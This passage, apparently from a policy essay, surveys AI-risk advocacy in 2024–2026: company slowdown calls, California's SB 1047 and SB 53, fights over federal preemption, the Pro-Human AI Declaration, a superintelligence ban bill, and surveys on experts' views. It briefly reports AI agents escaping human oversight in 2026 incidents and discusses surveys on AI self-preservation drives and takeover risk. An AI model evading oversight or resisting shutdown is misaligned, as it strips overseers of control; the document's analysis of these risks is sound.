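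A letter from July 2026 provides a partial version of that test. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed it, urging the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. ABC7 New York's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) names OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders among them. Evidently, company staff will sign a joint request about the speed of AI development in large numbers. The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", which is much milder than calling for a prohibition and so easier to agree with. Signing was also safer for their careers because both OpenAI and Anthropic spoke in favour of pacing.

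Hassabis joined Musk and Altman in endorsing Amodei's September essay on slowing down. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, wrote that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk had signed the pause letter. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, their support for a slowdown was a bid to capture regulators or influence the midterm elections.

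Amodei's essay still warned of catastrophe, so his absence in 2025 probably doesn't mean he had stopped believing in the danger. He also argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China without letting Chinese projects pull ahead. That is a disagreement about remedies, and it would apply to a prohibition that China ignored. It is also a convenient position for the head of a company that would go on building AI under his plan. His words alone can't show whether he would hold the same view if he had no company to run.

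## Alliances with labour, faith and consumer groups, 2024 to 2026

AI researchers and campaigners wrote the early statements, and outsiders could only add their names. From 2024, AI-risk groups also worked with unions, churches and consumer organisations, sometimes on texts those allies had helped draft and sometimes on bills nearing a vote. Allies have to be more specific when they work on a bill than when they sign a petition, because a bill has to state who must do what and what happens if they don't.

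### A Californian bill and a bar on state laws

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire independent auditors. The state could have sued them if a model caused a disaster.

Three organisations sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped shape it and lobbied for it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund worried about catastrophe, Economic Security Project Action campaigned against concentrated economic power, and Encode Justice organised young people. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, and Elon Musk also backed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some, and then said the bill's benefits probably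 outweighed its drawbacks.

The bill's opponents were just as varied. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate AI rather than the states. Meta and many academics feared the bill would harm openly released models, and several Californian Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also objected. The state legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He said it covered the largest models regardless of their use, ignored smaller ones that might be as dangerous, and could give the public a false sense of security.

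In 2025 Congress fought over preemption, in which a federal law overrides or bars state laws on the same subject. Republicans added a ten-year bar on state AI laws to a budget bill, and the House passed the bill by one vote. The Senate's version would have withheld federal broadband money from states that regulated AI. Republican governors opposed the bar in defence of states' rights, as did attorneys general from both parties who wanted to keep the laws they enforced. Child-safety groups wanted rules on chatbots. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. AI-risk groups wanted states to be free to pass safety laws as long as Congress passed none. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

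In these two cases, blocking a measure united more groups than passing one. A ban on all state AI laws threatened everyone who had such a law or wanted one, and the groups fighting the ban didn't have to agree on what those laws should contain. The supporters of SB 1047 had to defend one text, including its cost threshold and audits, against people who disliked different parts of it. But SB 1047's opponents were also a blocking coalition, and they won too, which suggests that blocking is easier for everyone, including AI companies.

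The Senate was also less united than the 99 votes suggest. Ted Cruz, the provision's main champion, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. A few days earlier, he and Blackburn had agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for laws on child safety and musicians' likenesses. She withdrew from the deal after other opponents attacked it. If she had kept to it, some of the groups fighting the provision would have got what they wanted and might have dropped their opposition.

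Neither result was final. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it. A year later Newsom ordered officials to speed up a state law calling for independent oversight of AI companies, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *'It doesn't take a genius to say, "slow it down"'* (2026). In Washington, President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so a coalition that stops a bill may have to oppose it again in another form.

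### How the Pro-Human AI Declaration was made

The Future of Life Institute wanted an alliance that could push for policies as well as block them. Max Tegmark invited people from outside the AI world and tested the idea at a small meeting in Manhattan. About 90 people then met at a Marriott in New Orleans. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) dates that meeting to 26–28 January, although The Verge's reporter put it in early January.

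Nguyen (2026) reported in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that nobody at the meeting knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. Union representatives sat next to church leaders and conservative academics. People who had helped persuade Bernie Sanders to run for president met commentators from Trump's movement. The attendance list is still private, so outsiders know only about the people who chose to talk.

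The institute chose not to invite anyone from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, had noticed that companies' size and money led their views to dominate other events. Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the institute, said that some former colleagues now ran companies racing to build human-level AI. Several of those colleagues had endorsed the Asilomar principles in 2017, so excluding the industry was a change of method.

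Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, the institute's announcement, describes several drafting workshops before the guests ratified the text. It has 33 principles under five headings:

- keeping humans in charge
- avoiding concentration of power
- protecting the human experience
- human agency and liberty
- responsibility and accountability for AI companies

According to Nguyen, 94% of the people at the meeting approved even the least popular principle, which means about five of the 90 voters objected to it. As in the Asilomar calculation, if every principle got exactly 94% and objections to different principles were independent, only about 13% of the guests would have accepted all 33. The published text avoids this problem by having signatories agree with the "spirit" of the principles. That makes it easier to sign, but it makes a signature weak evidence of support for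 any single principle.

Another reason for the high approval is that the organisers had picked people who were already fed up with technology companies. The vote shows that unions and evangelicals with that complaint could agree on its remedies, but not that unions and evangelicals in general would.

One of the declaration's principles is the institute's October 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence, with both of its conditions. In effect, the institute kept this request but changed the claim that introduces it. The preamble warns of a "race to replace" people, first as creators, counsellors, carers and companions, and then in most jobs and decisions. The word "extinction" does not appear in the declaration.

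Some of the drafting combines two groups' concerns in one sentence. The principle on personal liability would make executives criminally responsible for prohibited products aimed at children and for systems that cause catastrophic harm, so a parents' group and an AI-risk group can each find their own demand in it.

The participants' reasons differed. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, missed the meeting but helped with the drafting. She thought her union could put only limited pressure on lawmakers by itself, but that lawmakers would get nervous if it stood with other unions, religious organisations and some political opponents. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's programme, compared AI to poison in the water supply, which most people would oppose whatever their party. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think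 tank, saw a "transhumanist project" to supplant people and their families. Alan Minsky, who runs the Progressive Democrats of America, complained that wealth was badly distributed.

This looks mostly like an incompletely theorised agreement. The principles against legal personhood for AI and in favour of labels on AI-made content are specific enough that a union and a church would probably apply them the same way. "Shared Prosperity" is closer to a conflationary alliance, because its only requirement is that the benefits of AI be shared broadly. In June 2026 Sanders proposed a public wealth fund paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. The conservative and progressive signatories might well disagree about whether that was what they had meant.

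The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists 908 people and 313 organisations as signatories, up from a little over 100 individuals at the launch. Although companies were excluded from the discussions, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division and announced a superintelligence team there in November 2025, has signed. He has publicly objected to treating AI models as if they were people, so the ban on AI personhood may have appealed to him more than the prohibition on superintelligence.

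The institute had launched an advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, in February, before it released the declaration. It budgeted up to $8 million for the advertisements, which were running in five states by early March. As a charity, it can't endorse candidates. The campaign group Ekō turned the declaration into a public petition, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Ekō, 2026), and told its supporters that AI was raising energy bills, addicting children and spreading propaganda. A separate body, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, has more than 50 member organisations on four continents. Its work includes coordinating policy, designing safer AI systems and testing which messages move people to act. Its steering committee consists of the Future of Life Institute, the Montreal research institute Mila, the Omidyar philanthropy, Project Liberty and Ergo Impact. The committee includes no union or church,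 although unions and faith groups were the most striking names on the declaration.

### What one union body put in writing

The Tech Institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, signed the declaration. The Future of Life Institute first gave The Verge the impression that the federation itself had signed, and The Verge later corrected this. The difference matters because the federation, unlike its Tech Institute, speaks for millions of members.

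The AFL-CIO Tech Institute also published its own *Supplemental Statement* (2026) on 4 March, the day of the launch. In it, the institute supports the "spirit" of the principles and affirms the five headings by name. It adds that work is essential to human dignity and should be central to any debate about AI. It also lists eight policies it wants, including stronger rights to collective bargaining, protection for copyright, a say for workers in AI research, and better terms when governments buy AI.

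Most of these requests are missing from the declaration, which never mentions unions, collective bargaining or copyright. The supplement affirms "Keeping Humans in Charge" but never mentions superintelligence, and a reader can't tell whether those who wrote it would work for the prohibition under that heading.

They also disagree with many AI-risk groups about what AI is likely to do. They warn against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable and stress the technology's limits and the knowledge that hands-on work requires. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years thinks those limits will soon disappear. Both can still want people to stay in control, the first because they don't trust the machines to do the work well and the second because they fear that more capable machines may be impossible to stop.

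The Tech Institute does not reject any principle in its supplement, so "reservations" is a slightly strong word. The supplement is still unusually useful evidence, because in it the Tech Institute stated its own priorities on the day it signed. Anyone who later finds it campaigning for bargaining rights and ignoring superintelligence can't accuse it of having hidden those priorities. Critch's conflationary alliances depend on members not noticing such differences, whereas this alliance had a place on its website to publish them.

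### A minimum for the Senate and a bill for a ban

In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped human oversight in several incidents and staff at AI companies began to speak out. Twenty organisations cited both in a letter to the Senate's leaders on 16 September, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published. They asked for safety standards that the government sets and enforces, compulsory independent audits, and a federal floor that leaves states free to go further. They called these measures a minimum and did not ask for a pause or a ban.

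All three sponsors of SB 1047 signed the letter, as did Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies. No unions or churches signed. A short deadline may be the reason, or labour and faith groups may have cared less about a letter that focused on the most advanced models.

| Text | Danger | Request | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
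| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Machines replacing people, concentrated power, harm to children and families | 33 principles, including a conditional prohibition on superintelligence | Unions, faith groups, conservatives, progressives and AI-risk groups |
| Letter to Senate leaders, 16 September 2026 | Catastrophic and "plausibly existential" risks | Binding standards, independent audits, no loss of state powers | AI-risk, consumer and democracy groups, and a conservative think tank |
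| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 23 September 2026 | Loss of human control, and the power of a few companies | A permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause until a new agency has written rules | Progressive lawmakers, some AI company staff and an environmental group |

The declaration and the letter differ in both what they claim and what they ask for. Unions signed a text that asks for a prohibition on superintelligence but doesn't mention extinction, while consumer groups signed one that calls the danger plausibly existential but asks only for standards and audits. The extinction claim and the demand for a prohibition each seem acceptable to allies outside AI, but the whole range of groups has not yet signed a text that contains both.

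Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, signed the Senate letter as an individual. MIRI wants a worldwide halt, but the letter calls its safeguards a minimum, so he could support them without saying they are enough. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised two texts calling for a prohibition, also signed.

A week later Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the bill they had announced on 3 September. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office had presented it as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that people can't control. That description combined a populist complaint about power with the AI-risk groups' main fear. The bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would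 have to submit plans before developing advanced systems and get approval before releasing them. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

The bill's ban is permanent, so it is stricter than the declaration's conditional prohibition. It may also cover much more. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Most researchers would use the term "human-level AI" for a system that merely matches people. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that, on the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model that its president said might be powerful enough to count as human-level. Someone who signed the declaration could therefore refuse to support the bill without being inconsistent.

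The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that had signed the Senate letter, declined to endorse Sanders and Casar's proposal. Its head, Brendan Steinhauser, said the two deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that a "more measured approach" was necessary. He had already called for Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to reach an enforceable deal to end the "reckless competition". Disagreement about the remedy is a more likely explanation than reluctance by Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, to back two progressives, because his group had signed a letter with Public Citizen and Demand Progress Action a week earlier.

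Some people inside the companies went further than he did. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, publicly supported the bill, as did Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who said he wasn't speaking for his employer. Working for an AI company didn't prevent them from asking for a ban, but a few volunteers can't show how many colleagues agreed and kept quiet.

The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, even though a poll reported by Common Dreams found 68% of likely voters in favour. It has now been introduced in both chambers and has some support from environmentalists, for whom the risk of extinction has become another reason to fight companies they already opposed. Food & Water Watch, best known for campaigning on food, water and energy, tells supporters in its petition *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that top AI scientists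 see a greater than 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity. William Lawrence, a founder of the climate group Sunrise Movement who was running for Congress in Michigan, asked for a pause on both AI development and data centre construction.

### The company leaders' slowdown

In the same month, the heads of the AI companies were having a separate argument, mostly about whether rival companies should coordinate and who should check them. Dario Amodei proposed that companies give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks, badges and company laptops, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. He also wanted governments to help companies coordinate, first among democracies and then with authoritarian states.

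Several leaders who agreed with his direction had other ideas about who should evaluate AI models. Demis Hassabis favoured a standards body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, probably paid for by the industry so that it could afford good engineers. Musk doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was safe to release, and suggested giving competitors a week or two to examine it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" and embedded evaluators, but didn't want a handful of companies in control. Sam Altman stressed that pacing doesn't mean stopping and that progress would stay rapid.

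Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed the whole idea. According to the Associated Press's *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, Zuckerberg thought liability for harm already gave each company enough reason to be careful. Huang wanted no new laws or regulations and trusted the market.

Commercial interest could explain both sides of this division. A slowdown might reduce demand for Nvidia's chips and stop Meta from catching up, while a coordinated slowdown might protect the companies in front. Commercial interest therefore doesn't help much in deciding whether anyone is sincere. Musk's history is a little more informative, because he supported SB 1047 in 2024, when he already owned an AI company that the bill would have covered.

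The slowdown proposals overlapped somewhat with the Senate letter, particularly on independent evaluation, and OpenAI was by then asking for mandatory national safety requirements. The two sides disagreed most about who should write the rules. The letter's signers insisted that "the government, not AI companies" should do so, and the declaration includes a principle that companies should not have undue influence over rules that govern them. An industry-funded standards body or a system of checks by competitors would probably fail that test. A joint text asking only for outside inspection might attract both sides, but they would have to leave out who appoints the inspectors.

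### Whether preemption divides the allies

Preemption is an obvious issue over which these alliances could split, because a federal law might give one ally what it wants and take something from another. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, the government would require audits of the leading developers twice a year.

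The allies objected separately but did not divide. Unions and consumer advocates attacked the freeze, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

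*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on 14 September that senators were negotiating over a draft that combined a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models with a provision overriding state AI laws. Many AI-risk groups had wanted something close to that blocking power for years, so the draft was a harder test of their alliance with consumer groups. On 16 September, several of them still signed the letter opposing any loss of state powers, so preemption had not split them from the consumer groups at that point.

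A federal deal could still divide the letter's signers, because the reason they give is narrower than their request. They ask Congress to let states add rules of their own, but argue only that weaker federal laws shouldn't replace strong state ones. If Congress offered a strict federal licence for the most advanced models and overrode every state law on AI, an AI-risk group might think that a good trade, while a union would lose state rules on AI in the workplace and a parents' group would lose rules on chatbots. If Congress instead overrode only the state safety laws for advanced models, the AI-risk groups would have something to lose, and their allies could accept the deal.

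Cruz tried something similar with Blackburn in 2025. When she withdrew, she said Congress shouldn't stop states from protecting their citizens until it had passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy. So she was open to preemption on that condition, and other members of that coalition presumably have conditions of their own.

By October no single bill dominated the debate. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for catastrophic risks on the same day that a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) describes a letter in which Guardrails Action threatened "active, mobilized opposition" to candidates who wouldn't commit to safety regulation. The threat put more pressure on Democrats,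 who wanted progressive votes, than on the Republicans who controlled Congress.

### Whether the alliances changed any outcome

The 2025 Senate vote is the best candidate for a case where an alliance changed the outcome. Blackburn made a deal, a wide range of groups attacked it, and she abandoned it within about a day. The order of events suggests that the pressure mattered, but reports of which groups joined the opposition don't show how many of them were needed. Blackburn had objected to the provision before she made the deal. Even without AI-risk groups, she would have heard from Tennessee's music industry, and governors, attorneys general and parents would still have fought the provision.

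The different outcomes of SB 1047 and SB 53 are even harder to explain. SB 53 became law a year after SB 1047 failed, and by then its supporters had more allies and more practice. SB 53 was also much milder, and Anthropic endorsed it. Any of these differences might explain why Newsom signed it.

The Pro-Human AI Declaration has had hardly any results yet. Sanders spoke at a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington eight days before he unveiled his bill, and Bannon attended an AI conference with him that week. These events don't show that the bill originated in New Orleans, and people who had never heard of the declaration could have written the same bill. Sanders had announced it on 3 September, after a summer of AI accidents and warnings from company leaders, and he gave those leaders' admissions as his reason.

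Failed attempts to form alliances are also missing from the record. The institute has not published a list of the people who declined to go to New Orleans, or who went and refused to sign, and some unions and churches may have turned down AI-risk groups without anyone writing about it.

Drafts of the Senate bill would be better evidence of the letter's influence than its signatures. If the override of state laws was in the text on 14 September and gone soon after the letter arrived, the twenty organisations could reasonably claim to have helped remove it. Their claim would be stronger if a senator's staff had written down why they took it out.

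## Surveys and publication data on what divides the researchers

Surveys, interviews and published papers make it possible to check whether people who expect similar risks from AI also want similar things.

### What leading figures expect and want

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures working on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed the people due to attend. Fifty-nine of them let the organisers publish their answers. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or "permanent human disempowerment" before 2100 was 25%. The middle half of the estimates ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people said 70% or more.

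Some of that spread comes from the question's wording. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't call people disempowered if their considered preferences still had a major influence. Two people who expected the same future could therefore have given very different numbers. The question also covered every cause of catastrophe, and at least one respondent was thinking mostly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

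The respondents agreed more about timing. The organisers defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median respondent saw an even chance of reaching it by 2033, and the middle half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. People who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in timing account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With only 59 people, the correlation could be due to chance.

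Respondents also said where the field should put more or less effort. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more work on the danger that people would use AI to seize power, for instance by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. On a scale from −2 (much less effort) to +2 (much more), work on this danger averaged +0.78. Work on takeover by a misaligned AI, the field's traditional concern, averaged −0.14. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards less.

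The organisers then listed 14 kinds of work and let each person choose up to three that most needed significantly more resources. The most popular were advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15%. In attendees' memos for the meeting, the organisers found wide agreement that voluntary safety commitments need stronger governance, independent oversight and systematic transparency. Attendees disagreed in the memos about how well alignment research was going, and about whether using AI to do it was a plan or just a hope.

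Respondents' estimates of the danger differed by more than a factor of three, but they largely agreed that the field should put more into politics. The organisers did not ask which public message they would support, and someone who wants more advocacy may want to campaign for a ban or for audits. One respondent volunteered that a slowdown or pause should have been its own category and deserved much more effort, but accepted that it would be hard to achieve.

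### The invitations, and an earlier set of interviews

One critic complained that the organisers had mostly invited people who shared the views of a single circle connected with effective altruism, which he guessed represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He also said that the organisers had put memos by high-status people on the reading list, several of them arguing for more work on human takeover, and had then presented the attendees' answers as what the field's leaders believed.

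An organiser accepted that the selection was narrow, but thought this was fair for an event about existential risk. He doubted that the memos had much influence. The organisers highlighted some memos at the start, but attendees' votes soon decided which ones were prominent. Many people probably answered the survey before reading the memos, though he admitted that he didn't have full data on the timing.

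Another commenter replied that several groups worried about existential risk were outside the favoured circle: MIRI, PauseAI, academic machine learning researchers, Anthropic, and people who study the social and political side of safety. One attendee thought that roughly two and a half of those five had decent representation. If MIRI and PauseAI were among those that didn't, the survey probably understates the highest risk estimates and the support for a halt.

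The 17 interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety*, held between March 2023 and February 2024, also included no one from MIRI, which is a weakness. Even without MIRI, the interviewees disagreed about what to ask for. Seven emphasised regulation, most often compulsory safety tests before release, while two said they weren't enthusiastic about it. Three wanted to slow AI development, and three said that campaigning for a pause was one of the field's mistakes.

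Alex Turner, one of the 17, would have preferred AI to develop more slowly. He still opposed the proposals for a pause, which might have slowed it, because he thought they were a panicked response to baseless technical fears.

Six interviewees thought the field communicated badly, though they disagreed about how. Four thought some people came across as too extreme or weird. David Krueger thought his colleagues were too scared of sensational phrases such as "AI might take over", which he considered clear and good at getting attention. These counts are minimums, because not every subject came up in every interview.

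### Whether AI is a tool or an agent

Most AI researchers don't work on existential risk, but that doesn't show what they believe about it. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, mostly authors at a leading conference, and got 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics. Fewer than a tenth were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme in which Field did the study.

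He asked them to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For five of the statements, the table shows the share of all respondents who agreed, then each group's average rating.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
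| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| People can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The answers formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a tool that its users can control, and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch them off, and that others exaggerate the risks. People in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control. The safety researchers differed from everyone else much more on whether people could switch AI off than on whether it would try to preserve itself, though so few of them took part that their averages are rough.

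Agreeing that researchers "should be concerned" also commits a respondent to little. Since 77% agreed with that and 43% thought the risks overstated, at least 20% held both views. Those people might sign a statement that AI risk deserves attention, but would have little reason to support a ban.

Field also asked whether people knew the term "instrumental convergence", the argument that almost any goal would give an AI reason to avoid shutdown. His results show that 21% knew the term well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. His summary says instead that only 21% had heard of it. Respondents who knew the safety literature better were less likely to think the risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read it.

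That may be partly right, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety. About half of the respondents expected AI to develop self-preservation drives, so many had come across the idea without knowing its name. Field also had each person read one of four short passages, assigned at random. Three warned about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article. Opinions hardly changed, and the differences between passages were not statistically significant. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result does not support the hope that explaining the argument would be enough.

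One of his questions, about when people should build AGI, comes close to asking what they would request. Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", while opinions in industry varied more. Those who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about turning off a misbehaving AI 3.4 on average, and those who wanted AGI never to be built rated it 1.8. So among AI experts in general, different beliefs about control are associated with different wishes about what to build.

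Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a similar conclusion from arguments guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. They used several language models to split each argument into premises, and classified each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a belief about causes, a definition or a value. They compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones. The two sides seldom disagreed about current facts and differed mainly in their forecasts and beliefs about causes.

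Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology. LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulation the way a spam filter blocks junk mail, and countermeasures to keep up with new dangers as they have before. Yampolskiy thinks that keeping a superintelligence safe forever would require software with no bugs for a century or more, and that one failure could be final. Values and definitions mattered more when guests discussed AI companions, because they disagreed about what counts as real human connection.

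Speakers left more than 40% of their value judgements unstated, so the models had to infer these from the rest of the argument and may have missed some. Still, people who disagree about a forecast can name events that would change their minds, which is harder when they disagree about what is good.

### What AI safety and AI ethics researchers hold against each other

The March 2023 pause letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, and four of the paper's authors objected. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) wrote that the harms of AI are already here and result from what people and companies do with automated systems. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

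According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four researchers agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed these proposals. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said it wasn't clear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant. She thought the letter promoted a view of AI that benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters, and said that ignoring harms already under way was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

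The four therefore accepted some of the letter's requests but rejected its claims, whereas the company heads who signed the extinction statement endorsed its claim but later declined to back a prohibition. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) records two further complaints, which apply better to the extinction statement than to the pause letter. One was that some of the signers ran the companies and could have paused on their own. The other came from Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics scholar, who called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference".

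In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) collected the complaints each side makes about the other, but warned that the usual descriptions of both sides are stereotypes. Ethics researchers say that safety researchers give probabilities of catastrophe without evidence and don't explain how AI would kill everyone. They see safety researchers as a narrow group, mostly affluent white men from elite universities, who claim to speak for humanity. They also say this group diverts money, recruits and regulators' attention from people whom AI is already hurting. Some also trace the ideas behind safety research to eugenics.

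Safety researchers complain that ethics researchers dismiss catastrophe without a sound argument and often resort to insults, such as comparing the worry to a religion. They object to people calling language models "spicy autocorrect" without considering what such models might become. They argue that if AI could soon escape human control, working only on bias is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. They also dispute the claim that they have more money than ethics researchers.

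Bristow and her colleagues describe real differences in belief and values between safety and ethics researchers. Safety researchers think that people will eventually be able to build an AI nobody can control, while ethics researchers consider this negligibly likely in the foreseeable future. Safety researchers also tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to the people who already bear the heaviest burdens. Because their values differ, the two groups would still disagree even if they agreed on the odds of an uncontrollable AI. Yet both doubt that technology companies take their responsibilities seriously, and they support many of the same policies.

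Some safety researchers blame their own side for the distance between them and AI ethics researchers. Eight of the 17 people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* called the safety field too insular, and two of those were referring to how it had treated AI ethics. Adam Gleave, a safety researcher, said the two groups usually want the same things in practice, such as more testing and independent audits.

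### How rarely the two fields write together

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are. They gathered 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. A language model then checked whether each match was really about safety or ethics, which left 6,442 papers. Of these, 44.6% matched only safety terms, 45.9% matched only ethics terms, and 9.5% matched both.

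Roytburg and Miller scored authors in the same way, by combining the scores of their papers, and studied the 4,564 people who had written at least two. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. A few well-connected people link the two fields. The 5% of authors with the most collaborators accounted for 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers.

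Both figures may overstate the divide. If a pure safety researcher and a pure ethics researcher write a paper together, it counts towards both their scores, so at least one of them becomes mixed. Two co-authors can therefore never be pure members of opposite sides, so the labels themselves create some of the separation. Mixed researchers made up 51% of the authors with two or more papers.

The importance of a few connectors is also mostly a feature of co-author networks in general. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the best-connected 5% still accounted for 86.4% of the chains. A more telling measure shows a real but moderate gap between the two groups. Within five co-author steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

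### Confrontation, silence, coexistence and bridging

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, classified papers as ethics or safety by their source rather than their wording. The 1,775 ethics papers are all those from the field's two main conferences since 2018. Safety has no equivalent conference, so they combined an existing collection of peer-reviewed work with papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, for a total of 1,780 safety papers.

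They then asked how each paper treats the other field. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read the full text where it was available and gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The first measures how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions, and the second measures how far it combines the two fields' concerns. Each score can be high or low, which gives four combinations.

| Way of dealing with the other field | What the paper does | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers | Papers in total |
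|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Discusses the other field in order to discredit it | 1.5% | 0.3% | 32 |
| Disengagement | Neither discusses the other field nor combines the two | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Includes both fields' concerns without examining where they conflict | 1.4% | 2.7% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | States the disagreement and works on a shared problem | 1.2% | 2.1% | 59 |

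The public quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety researchers is nearly absent from their papers, and 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mention the other field. Ethics papers are about four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other side, for instance by arguing that fears about losing control assume abilities that real systems often lack.

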